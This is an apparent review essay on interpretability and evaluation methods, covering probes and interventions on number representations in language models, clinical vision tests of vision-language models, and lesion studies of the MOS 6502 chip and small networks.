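$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(0.674\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln(1+w)}\right)$$

With w = 0.2, this observer would be right on 57% of pairs at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100% at a ratio of 3. Llama was right on 75.2% and 89.2%. Noise on a logarithmic scale cannot by itself explain why Llama did better than this observer on close pairs but worse on easy ones. Llama may have failed on easy pairs because it sometimes misread an expression.

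The prompt affected these results too. With the format that Cacioli had registered, accuracy was 50% because the models tended to choose the option in one position. Cacioli could measure a threshold only after labelling the options A and B and using each model's chat format. Even then, Mistral scored 50% when comparing two numbers written in digits. Cacioli attributes this to a missing link between Mistral's representation of numbers and its answers, and rules out formatting. But both models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons in another part of the study, so Mistral can compare written numbers with some prompts.

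### Representing a number and using it

Cacioli then changed the models' activations to see whether the logarithmic arrangement affected their answers. A linear probe identified a direction along which the activations varied with the logarithm of the number. Moving an activation along this direction should make the model treat the number as larger or smaller. As a control, Cacioli moved activations along random directions.

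The registered version of this test used comparisons so easy that the models almost always answered correctly, which left little room for the intervention to change anything. Cacioli therefore repeated it with the harder, differently written quantities. The table gives the effect of the number direction divided by the effect of a random direction.

| | An early layer | The layer with the clearest logarithmic geometry |
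|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.1 (layer 5) | 1.2 (layer 23) |
| Mistral | 2.9 (layer 13) | 2.3 (layer 22) |

In Llama, the number direction mattered most where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, and had almost no special effect where the pattern was strongest. This contrast was much smaller in Mistral on this measure. The absolute effects were small. At layer 5, moving the activation changed the probability of Llama's answer by 2.8 percentage points on average.

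The logarithmic pattern in layer 23 is therefore not evidence that Llama uses that layer to compare numbers. Hayne and colleagues' decoders also succeeded on units that could be removed without harming the network's performance.

The model may still use the information about size at layer 23, despite the weak effect there. The intervention tested only one direction, and the probe gave little basis for choosing it. With 4,096 weights to fit only 26 numbers, the probe fitted perfectly in every layer, and many other directions would have fitted just as well. Cacioli did check that the chosen direction roughly matched the main direction along which the number vectors varied. The model might also use size in a way that a single straight direction doesn't capture.

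Another possible explanation is that the vector was changed too late. Attention can copy information about a number to later tokens, and changing the vector at the number itself may then have little effect on the answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a shift of this kind by exchanging activations between versions of the same model. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. From the middle layers on, the difference between the versions' answers depended on the activations at the tokens after the text, not at the text itself.

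Cacioli calls logarithmic geometry necessary but not sufficient for comparing quantities. The study cannot show that it is necessary, because every model tested had this geometry. The evidence that it is not sufficient also has gaps. Both main models represented durations and distances logarithmically but performed at chance when comparing them. Those questions mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than comparing sizes. Cacioli planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it. A version of Llama without instruction tuning had equally strong geometry and scored 50% on numbers, but it could not follow the instruction to choose an answer.

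Laubrock's experiments provide clearer evidence that a model can represent a difference that its answers don't reflect. Linear probes separated human texts from AI texts well in six models, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A model that labels 30% of AI texts and 50% of human texts as AI has a d′ of −0.52. Moving the criterion raises or lowers both percentages together and cannot reverse their order, so reluctance to answer "AI" doesn't by itself explain the result.

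The training that turns a base model into an assistant lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 in this task. The same kind of training improved several models' answers when the task was to judge whether negated statements were true. Probes could already identify the true statements almost perfectly before that training. In both tasks, the base model already contained the information, and later training changed how the answers depended on that information.

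## Clinical vision tests given to vision-language models

When a patient has trouble seeing after a stroke, a neuropsychologist may use short tests that each target one ability, such as judging angles or naming objects. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs, of the University of Auckland, gave such tests to three vision-language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran the tests between August and November 2024, so the results describe models that are now about two years old. The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and the university summarises it in *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*.

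### Fifty-one tests and a clinical cut-off

The 51 tests came from six batteries and used 1,586 stimuli. Five of the batteries are neuropsychological, including the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery. The sixth, MindSet: Vision, recreates experiments from perceptual psychology. On each trial a model had to name something, compare two pictures, match a picture to a target or answer yes or no. Tangtartharakul and Storrs sent every trial as a separate request so that earlier trials could not influence later ones. They told the models to answer even when unsure. They used published human scores for 24 tests and recruited 60 people online for the other 27.

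The models did poorly on a Birmingham test in which they had to decide whether the small gaps in the outlines of two circles were in the same place. In another test, they had to name three capital letters. They matched people when the letters stood apart, but their accuracy fell considerably when letters overlapped. A trial counts as correct only if all three letters are right, so an observer who reads each letter correctly 90% of the time would name all three on only about 73% of trials.

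Clinicians commonly call a score a deficit if it lies more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. For a score x, a human average μ and a human standard deviation σ, the rule is

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} < -2$$

By this rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with a published or measured standard deviation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. If healthy people's scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would fall below the cut-off on any one test, so a typical healthy person would have about one deficit in 50 tests.

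All three models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They named ordinary objects, outlines and silhouettes as well as people did or slightly better. They were much worse at comparing lengths, sizes and angles, at matching unfamiliar shapes and at separating shapes that overlapped. On a scale where 0 means the same accuracy as people, their average for straightforward recognition was 0.46 higher than for simple comparisons and 0.70 higher than for overlapping or hidden shapes.

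Some individual scores are weaker evidence than this overall profile. Each test from the Leuven Perceptual Organization Test has only five trials with three options. All three models scored below chance on one of these tests, but a guesser would score that low, with one or none right, 46% of the time. The written methods also give the same instruction for all 11 Leuven tests, which is that one option contains the target drawing. That instruction doesn't fit a test of proportions or dot patterns, so it could have caused errors if the models received it.

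The models also scored below chance on a MindSet test in which one shape partly covers another. They had to choose which looked more like the target: a complete shape or one with the hidden part cut away. People tend to choose the complete shape, and the test scores that choice as correct. A low score therefore means a model chose differently from people, which could happen even if it represented every outline accurately.

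Tangtartharakul and Storrs point out that the naming tasks were mostly tests of object recognition, so the models' advantage there could come partly from the format. They also used one fixed prompt for each format and acknowledge that other wording might change the scores. The letter test avoids the problem of format because both versions are naming tasks and differ only in the overlap.

### Simple shapes and newer models

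*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar weaknesses using BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that include counting overlapping circles and following coloured lines on a simple subway map. GPT-4o already read ordinary eye charts, which show separate symbols, very well, so the researchers instead used shapes that were close together or overlapping. Four commercial models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Random guessing would score 24%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%.

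Errors that a clinician would record only as trouble with counting can have different causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting overlapping circles rose from 66% to 100% when the researchers moved the circles apart. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted pictures with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, apparently because the pictures resembled the Olympic logo.

Response bias also affected the scores. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked models whether two circles overlapped or touched. GPT-4o was right on 97% of pairs that overlapped by 5% of their diameter but on 18% of pairs separated by the same distance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64% of the overlapping pairs and 82% of the separated ones. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for Claude, so the models differed less in their ability to tell the two cases apart than in their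 tendency to answer yes.

No published study appears to have repeated the 51 tests on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how many of the original deficits remain. A related 2025 evaluation, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, required models to combine evidence from distant parts of an image, for instance by comparing two pictures or following a continuous contour. It reports that leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, barely beat chance on two versions of the tasks. It also notes that some of these models did well on earlier tests of simple shapes, which suggests that the weaknesses BlindTest exposed had already shrunk.

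*BabyVision* has 388 questions designed to require as little language as possible. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, lower than six-year-old children. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* shows that scores differ widely between tasks. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a combined score for newer models in *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench*.

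| Test | Best listed model | Model's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, all tasks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| BabyVision, tracing lines through crossings | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3% | near 100% |
| BabyVision, counting 3D blocks | not named | 20.5% | 100% |
| Three tests combined (May 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 98.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on the line-tracing task, where most other models scored zero. This is the clearest sign that a deficit is shrinking, though it has not disappeared. Models may have improved further on BabyVision since then. LLM Stats, another collection of scores, listed 68.5% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in June 2026. For BlindTest, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* listed only small models in April 2026. The best, with 8 billion parameters, scored 61.9, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2024. Small models evidently still struggle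 with simple shapes, but the list doesn't show how well the largest ones do.

GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which ask for quick visual judgements, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. To find out how much of the score came from guessing, the researchers asked the same questions without the images. The model then passed 6.6%, and only four tasks on all three attempts, so most of its successes depended on the images. In one case without an image, it correctly answered that an orchestra's director was too far away for a musician to touch, though it had no way of knowing this.

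The evidence suggests that at least some large models have improved on simple shapes and line tracing. Counting blocks remained very difficult for the models in BabyVision, and comparing distant parts of an image remained difficult for GPT-5. None of these results shows that models now match humans on a test where the original study found a deficit.

### Does the fault lie in seeing or in answering?

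In a vision-language model, a projection layer converts the vectors from the vision network (the encoder) into a form the language model can process. Suppose the model incorrectly classifies two circles as overlapping. The encoder may have lost information about the gap between them, or the language model may have received that information and failed to use it. Both faults can produce the same answers on every trial, so no score on a clinical test can distinguish them.

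Researchers can sometimes do so by training linear probes on the activations at different stages. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for every layer of both the encoder and the language model, and Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, also probe the projection between them. The possible results for the two circles are:

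| What goes wrong | Model's answer | Probe on the encoder | Probe late in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the gap | wrong | fails | fails |
| The language model loses the gap | wrong | succeeds | fails |
| The language model keeps the gap but doesn't use it | wrong | succeeds | succeeds |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues first suspected the encoder because it processes the image before the model receives the question, so it cannot select details according to what is asked. In a 2025 version of their paper, they tested this on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion parameters and Phi-3.5. Probes on the encoders solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, both before and after the projection layer, so the encoders had kept the necessary details without access to the question. A larger LLaVA-OneVision model, with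 the same type of encoder but a language model of 72 billion parameters, was also much better at identifying a circled letter, as would be expected if the language model had been the limit.

More recent models give similar results. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models could judge the slant of a surface from its texture. Linear probes on the visual vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B explained 83% to 99% of the variation in slant, depending on how the researchers defined it, but the model could not report slant reliably. Probes on three other models also pointed to a failure between vision and language. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probed the encoders of six models with altered images, including 83 on which one of the models had been insensitive to visual changes. The researchers kept the original and altered versions of each image together when they divided the data, so a probe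 could not succeed by memorising the image. A more flexible classifier did hardly any better than a linear one, which suggests the signal was easy to read.

A probe has an easier task than the model, however. In the two-circle experiment, the researchers had thousands of labelled images and trained each probe to answer only one question. The language model has to work out from a sentence which of the many properties in the visual vectors it needs. The information that a probe finds may also be in a form that the language model never learned to interpret. A probe can fail even when the information is present. For example, if a researcher averages the vectors from all parts of an image before training the probe, the average may lose the position of a small gap that the separate vectors preserve.

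Another approach is to change the format of the task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) presented visual puzzles, a spatial memory test and a card-sorting test as either text or images. The best models matched or exceeded people on all three text versions but generally did worse with images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the image. GPT-5 therefore probably had trouble getting the information from the picture rather than working out the answer, but the result does not show whether the encoder lost the information or the language model failed to read it.

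These studies show that a readout failure is likely in several small open models. The evidence doesn't extend directly to the three models that Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested, whose weights are private. Even in the open models, a researcher would still need to confirm the failure by intervening, as Cacioli did with numbers. One way would be to shift the encoder's output from "touching" towards "separate" and check whether the answer changes.

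### What a diagnosis would assume

The early preprint of the BlindTest paper compared the models' vision to that of a person with myopia or an intelligent blind person making guesses. The software developer Simon Willison objected to this framing in a post named after the paper, *Vision language models are blind* (Willison, 2024). GPT-4o's success with eye charts also counts against the myopia comparison, since a short-sighted person would struggle with small letters however far apart they were. The probe results suggest that the smaller models' encoders did not blur the gap either.

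Storrs told the University of Auckland that a person with the models' results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes and patterns that can follow damage to the visual cortex. But people with this condition usually have trouble recognising objects as well. Reports describe patients who recognise real objects but cannot identify geometric shapes or separate overlapping ones, a pattern Storrs calls "incredibly rare" in people.

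Clinicians interpret a test partly by what usually accompanies a poor score. A patient who can't compare two line lengths will probably have other visual problems too, so a short test of lines helps predict difficulties in everyday life. The models, however, scored poorly on lines but were excellent at recognizing objects. The test still measures how well a model compares lines, but researchers have to establish again, for models, what else a poor score predicts.

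The cut-off of two standard deviations also depends on how much people differ from one another. These invented figures show the effect:

| | Human average | Standard deviation | Deficit below | Superhuman above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 98% | 1.5% | 95% | 101% |
| Difficult test | 75% | 15% | 45% | 105% |

A model that scores 94% on the easy test has a deficit, even though it makes only four more errors per hundred trials than people do, while a model that makes 25 more on the difficult test, scoring 50%, does not. Neither test can reveal superhuman performance, because the required score is above 100%. Tangtartharakul and Storrs found only one or two superhuman scores per model, perhaps partly because of the ceiling on easy tests. The number of deficits is therefore best read alongside the size of each shortfall, which the researchers also report.

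Norms also apply only to the format in which they were collected. On the puzzle test given as both text and images, people scored about 0.44 with text and 0.81 with images, while the models did better with text. A model can therefore seem impaired or gifted depending on which version the researcher chooses.

The terms "deficit" and "agnosia" suggest that a system has lost an ability it once had. The three models had no known damage and may never have learned to compare lines, so their results resemble gaps in learning more than the effects of a lesion, and there is no damaged part to locate.

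Storrs's explanation for the weaknesses is roughly that training data contain many pictures with the names of objects, but few captions that specify the size, shape and position of individual lines. The successful probes show that at least some encoders represent such details anyway, so models may instead fail to learn from the captions how to connect those details with words. In line with this, *Anchored, Not Graded* reports that models judged slant reasonably well after training on the task itself. Tangtartharakul and Storrs doubted that small updates to the same kind of training would remove the weaknesses, but did not consider them insurmountable. They suggested more detailed captions, different encoders and further training of the language part.

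## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check a diagnosis of an old computer chip against a full account of how the chip works, but no such account exists for GPT-4o. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard tools of neuroscience to such a chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* and compared the results with what its engineers know.

### Lesions to a microprocessor

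The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran home computers such as the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of real chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the transistors, which are electrical switches, were connected. The resulting simulation contains 3,510 transistors, and the experimenter can read or change any of them at any moment, without noise.

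Engineers understand the chip at several levels. It reads an instruction from memory and then changes a number in one of its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges data with other chips. An arithmetic unit does the adding. Its adder is built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the tools of neuroscience could recover this hierarchy, including how each part's output depends on its input.

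"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used three games as the simulated chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow to play them, so the study only tested whether each game started. Each lesion forced one transistor to stay on, and a game counted as lost if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
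|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", because Donkey Kong doesn't start without them but the other two games do. The lesion result is correct, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use.

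For example, suppose a lesion stops the adder from carrying from the lowest four binary digits to the next four. Then 9 + 8 gives 1 instead of 17, while 3 + 4 still gives 7. If Donkey Kong has to add 9 and 8 while starting, and the other games add only small numbers, the lesion stops only Donkey Kong. But it would also stop any other program that needs to add 12 and 5. Testing a fourth game could therefore shorten the list of transistors that seem specific to Donkey Kong, but not lengthen it.

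The type of lesion also matters. If a transistor is stuck on, it permanently connects two wires, which can corrupt signals it normally doesn't affect. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and it could stop a game that never needed the transistor to switch on.

For the tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike". They plotted each transistor's recent activity against the brightness of the pixel the chip had last sent to the screen during Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.

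Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If a program clears its memory while the screen is dark and adds numbers while drawing bright shapes, every active transistor in the adder will seem tuned to bright pixels. An experimenter could remove this correlation by changing a pixel's brightness while keeping the rest of the program the same.

Other analyses were partly successful. The researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some components followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading and writing memory, but the researchers recognised these signals by comparing the components with 25 signals they already knew. Another method inferred that one region influenced another if the first region's past activity helped predict the second's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator,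 the register that holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

### The argument and the replies

Jonas and Kording's argument runs:

1. The engineers' account of the chip is correct, and a good explanation would resemble it.
2. Standard methods did not recover that account, even with complete data, and some of their results suggested false explanations.
3. The chip should be easier to analyse than a brain, because it is smaller, has no randomness and contains only one type of transistor.
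4. If methods fail on the easier system, there is little reason to expect them to explain the harder one.
5. More data about the brain will therefore not be enough without better methods.

The third premise is the most disputed. In *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), a news article about the study, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux objects that the 6502 is about as unlike a brain as it could be, because it runs its instructions in sequence while a brain does many computations at once. A system that is simpler overall can still be harder to analyze with a particular method. Jonas and Kording accept that the brain is not a processor, but reply that the brain also contains modules that change how they route signals, and rhythms that may act as clocks. They see little reason to think the methods would be more meaningful when applied to a brain.

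The comparison with trained networks has another weakness. The designers of the 6502 finished it before any of these games existed, so they could not have designed a transistor specifically for Donkey Kong. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights for its task, so a scene classifier can develop units that matter mainly for ski resorts. The chip more closely resembles a large language model, which uses the same parts for many different requests. A head that seems specific to one kind of prompt may perform an operation that other prompts also need.

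Another objection is that three video games are a poor set of behaviours. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. In slides for a talk, hosted by the Salk Institute, Kording also says the problem with the lesion study was that it used a complex game instead of "targeted instructions". In the invented example, a researcher could run hundreds of additions with the faulty transistor. Every sum that needs the missing carry would be exactly 16 too small, and every other sum would be correct. The same lesion would then lead almost directly to the right explanation.

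Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain, but researchers who study language models can write pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. The objection therefore weakens the argument against well-designed ablations of networks, but not against ablations scored only on broad benchmarks.

A better hypothesis would also have led to better experiments. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. This implies that the methods can test a good idea, but it doesn't explain where the idea comes from. Brown had made a similar point in a fable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer, selects the few that have only a video problem, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card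 is necessary. This is more useful than a list of transistors because the card is a separate module, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

The first premise depends on what counts as understanding. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as a faithful and economical summary of a computation. By this definition, the simulation of the 6502 is not an explanation, because it reproduces the chip's behaviour perfectly but leaves nothing out. The claim "This transistor runs Donkey Kong" also fails, because it is economical but not faithful.

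*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the argument to AI, claiming that attention maps, probes and activation patching (replacing an activation with one from another input) find only correlations in systems that nobody has properly specified. This claim is too broad, because patching is an intervention and can test a precise prediction about what a part does, as the additions would on the chip.

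### Lesioning every part of a small network

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did a similar exhaustive lesion study on a network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary procedure determined its connections and their weights. The network's input was 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game, and its output was one of six actions. It scored 337 on average, better than random play (148) but far below people (1,652).

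Fakhar and Hilgetag removed neurons one at a time and found that removing neuron 0 had almost no effect. When they then removed connections one at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage. This did more damage than removing the neuron along with all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself.

Removing one of a neuron's connections can do more harm than removing the whole neuron. Suppose a neuron stops the network from shooting, and its connection to itself normally switches it off again. If only that connection is removed, the neuron stays on and the network never shoots. Removing the whole neuron also removes the stop signal, so the network can play almost as before. Neurologists know of similar cases, in which a second injury partly restores an ability that the first one disrupted.

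Fakhar and Hilgetag also estimated Shapley values by lesioning many combinations of parts. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and most of its importance came from the self-connection. The researchers conclude that single lesions gave biased results. But the single lesion correctly showed that removing neuron 0 from the intact network barely reduced performance. The neuron's high Shapley value must come from versions of the network in which other parts were already missing.

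Lesioning combinations of transistors would not have explained how the chip works either, because even a precise score for each transistor's contribution to starting Donkey Kong would not show that any of them helped perform addition.

### Trained networks as a test bed

Lindsay prefers trained networks to a microprocessor for testing the tools of neuroscience. The units in these networks combine weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do, so the networks are less likely to violate a tool's assumptions. Some tools still can't be tested this way, such as those that relate random variation in one neuron's firing to variation in another's, because most networks lack this noise.

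Lindsay considers it an advantage for testing that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, although this seems a serious drawback. A researcher who already knows the answer may credit the method with finding it, and hand-made test cases tend to contain only the simple mechanisms that people expect. The first problem arose with the six components from the 6502, where the researchers could recognise the clock only because they knew it was there.

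The explanation Lindsay wants is a simplified set of steps by which the network turns its input into its output. Lindsay grades each attempt to find one:

1. The analysis gives no result, or none that anyone can interpret.
2. The result offers some intuition but doesn't suggest an experiment.
3. The result suggests a specific new experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

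For example, a network might classify handwritten digits despite several types of added noise. An analysis that separates the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise would reach the third grade. The analysis would reach the fourth grade if removing the noise components then improved the network's accuracy. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks beforehand and reporting every outcome, including failures.

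On this scale, the label "Donkey Kong transistor" would reach only the third grade. It predicts that other programs will run with the transistor disabled, and a program that adds 12 and 5 would prove it wrong. But an unlucky choice of program could confirm it, as Space Invaders and Pitfall already seem to. The fourth grade is therefore strong evidence only if rival explanations predict a different result from the experiment.

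Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau repeated the proposal in their 2023 paper *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. Lindsay has since suggested merging the study of brains and networks into a single field, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit most.

*Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) gives an example that also tests linear classifiers, a common tool in neuroscience. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and tried to read the position of the pieces from its activations. Linear classifiers did poorly, while nonlinear ones did better. When the researchers changed the activations so that the nonlinear classifier output a different board, the model's moves changed too.

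The linear classifiers did poorly partly because they were looking for black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear classifiers work well if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead. The colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn, so a single direction can't indicate a piece's colour on every turn. A decoder can therefore fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable, even when the network represents the information in a simple form.

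### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can also build a network whose workings they know in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and a later attention head averages the marks up to that point. For the text "x a x", the outputs are 1, ½ and ⅔. Because the compiler assigns each step to a known part of the network, researchers can count how many of the necessary parts an ablation method finds and how many idle parts it wrongly includes.

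Compiled networks are unusually tidy because Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so they have no superposition unless someone compresses them afterwards. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains transformers to follow a chosen program. During training, a part's activation is replaced with its value for a different input, and the network is penalised if its output doesn't change as the program's would. In the example above, changing the first mark from 1 to 0 should lower the last output from ⅔ to ⅓. Another penalty discourages parts outside the planned circuit from affecting the output.

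A network like this has more natural weights, and its workings are still known. But the extra penalty discourages backup heads outside the circuit, like those in GPT-2 that masked the effect of removing the name movers. A method could do well on these networks and still miss parts of other networks when later layers compensate for their removal.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared many methods in *MIB*, a benchmark that includes one of the planted networks as well as ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated the effects of ablations from gradients or trained a mask to choose which parts to keep. The best method for locating a particular variable learned a direction from labelled examples and interventions. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons for this task. Most of these comparisons used models without a planted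 answer, where a circuit scores well if it reproduces the model's behaviour. Different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a method found the parts the model normally uses.

Even if researchers could score every candidate circuit perfectly, they would still have to search through the candidates. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many such searches are intractable in simple feedforward networks, meaning that no efficient algorithm can solve them for every network unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. For many of them, finding a good approximation is also intractable. These results concern the worst case, and searching a trained network may be much easier.

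They also showed that some less ambitious searches are easy. A researcher could put the 3,510 transistors in any order and keep only the first k working. Donkey Kong starts when all of them work and doesn't when none do, so the researcher can repeatedly halve the range and find, in at most 12 tests, a value of k for which the game starts with the first k transistors but not with the first k − 1. The last of these k transistors is indispensable to the set, but the rest may include hundreds that do nothing, and a different order would usually give a different set.

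### What each kind of evidence supports

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers should explain a system at several levels, from the task it solves to the parts that carry it out, and use findings at each level to constrain the others. Hu and colleagues consider this a high-level framework that leaves open how to get from a particular result to a claim about a mechanism, and they set out principles for each step in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The table applies the main distinctions to a transistor in the 6502, again using the invented carry fault.

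| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the chip study offers |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present: activity reveals the pixel's brightness | Brightness can be predicted from activity | Tuning curves |
| Information is used: the chip sets brightness with it | Changing only this information changes the pixel as predicted | No such test, and the design rules it out for the five displayed transistors |
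| The part is causally relevant to Donkey Kong | A lesion stops the game | Lesion results |
| The part has a particular causal role: it carries a digit | Only sums that need the carry fail, each by 16 | No such test |
| The parts are organised as an adder | Changing one part's output affects the others in the predicted order | Known from the design, not from the experiments |

The errors in the chip study come from moving down the table without the necessary evidence. Even a tuning curve and a lesion result for the same part do not show that the chip uses the information the part is tuned to. At least 44% of the lesions stopped Space Invaders, so if brightness tuning is unrelated to the effect of a lesion, at least about 44% of the tuned transistors will also be necessary for the game. A researcher who found a transistor that was both tuned and necessary might wrongly conclude that the chip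 uses it to set the brightness of pixels. To show that a system uses information, Hu and colleagues recommend selectively removing or changing that information, since disabling the whole part is too crude, and checking whether later computations change as expected.

Working out how a system is organised often requires more than one lesion. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When the researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced the region in both halves, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and, if intact, restore the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

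Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold for a different system. Engineers can build an adder in several ways, so an explanation of the 6502 in terms of addition would also apply to a chip with a different layout, while a list of numbered transistors would not. Similarly, studies of language models have found that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training while the attention heads that carry it out change.

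A researcher who followed all these principles would have rejected the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor. Finding the adder is harder, because researchers have to propose an operation before they can test its causal role, and these principles are no help in coming up with one. The team that studied curve detectors could guess the operation from pictures, but someone studying the chip would think to look for a carry because they already know that computers add.
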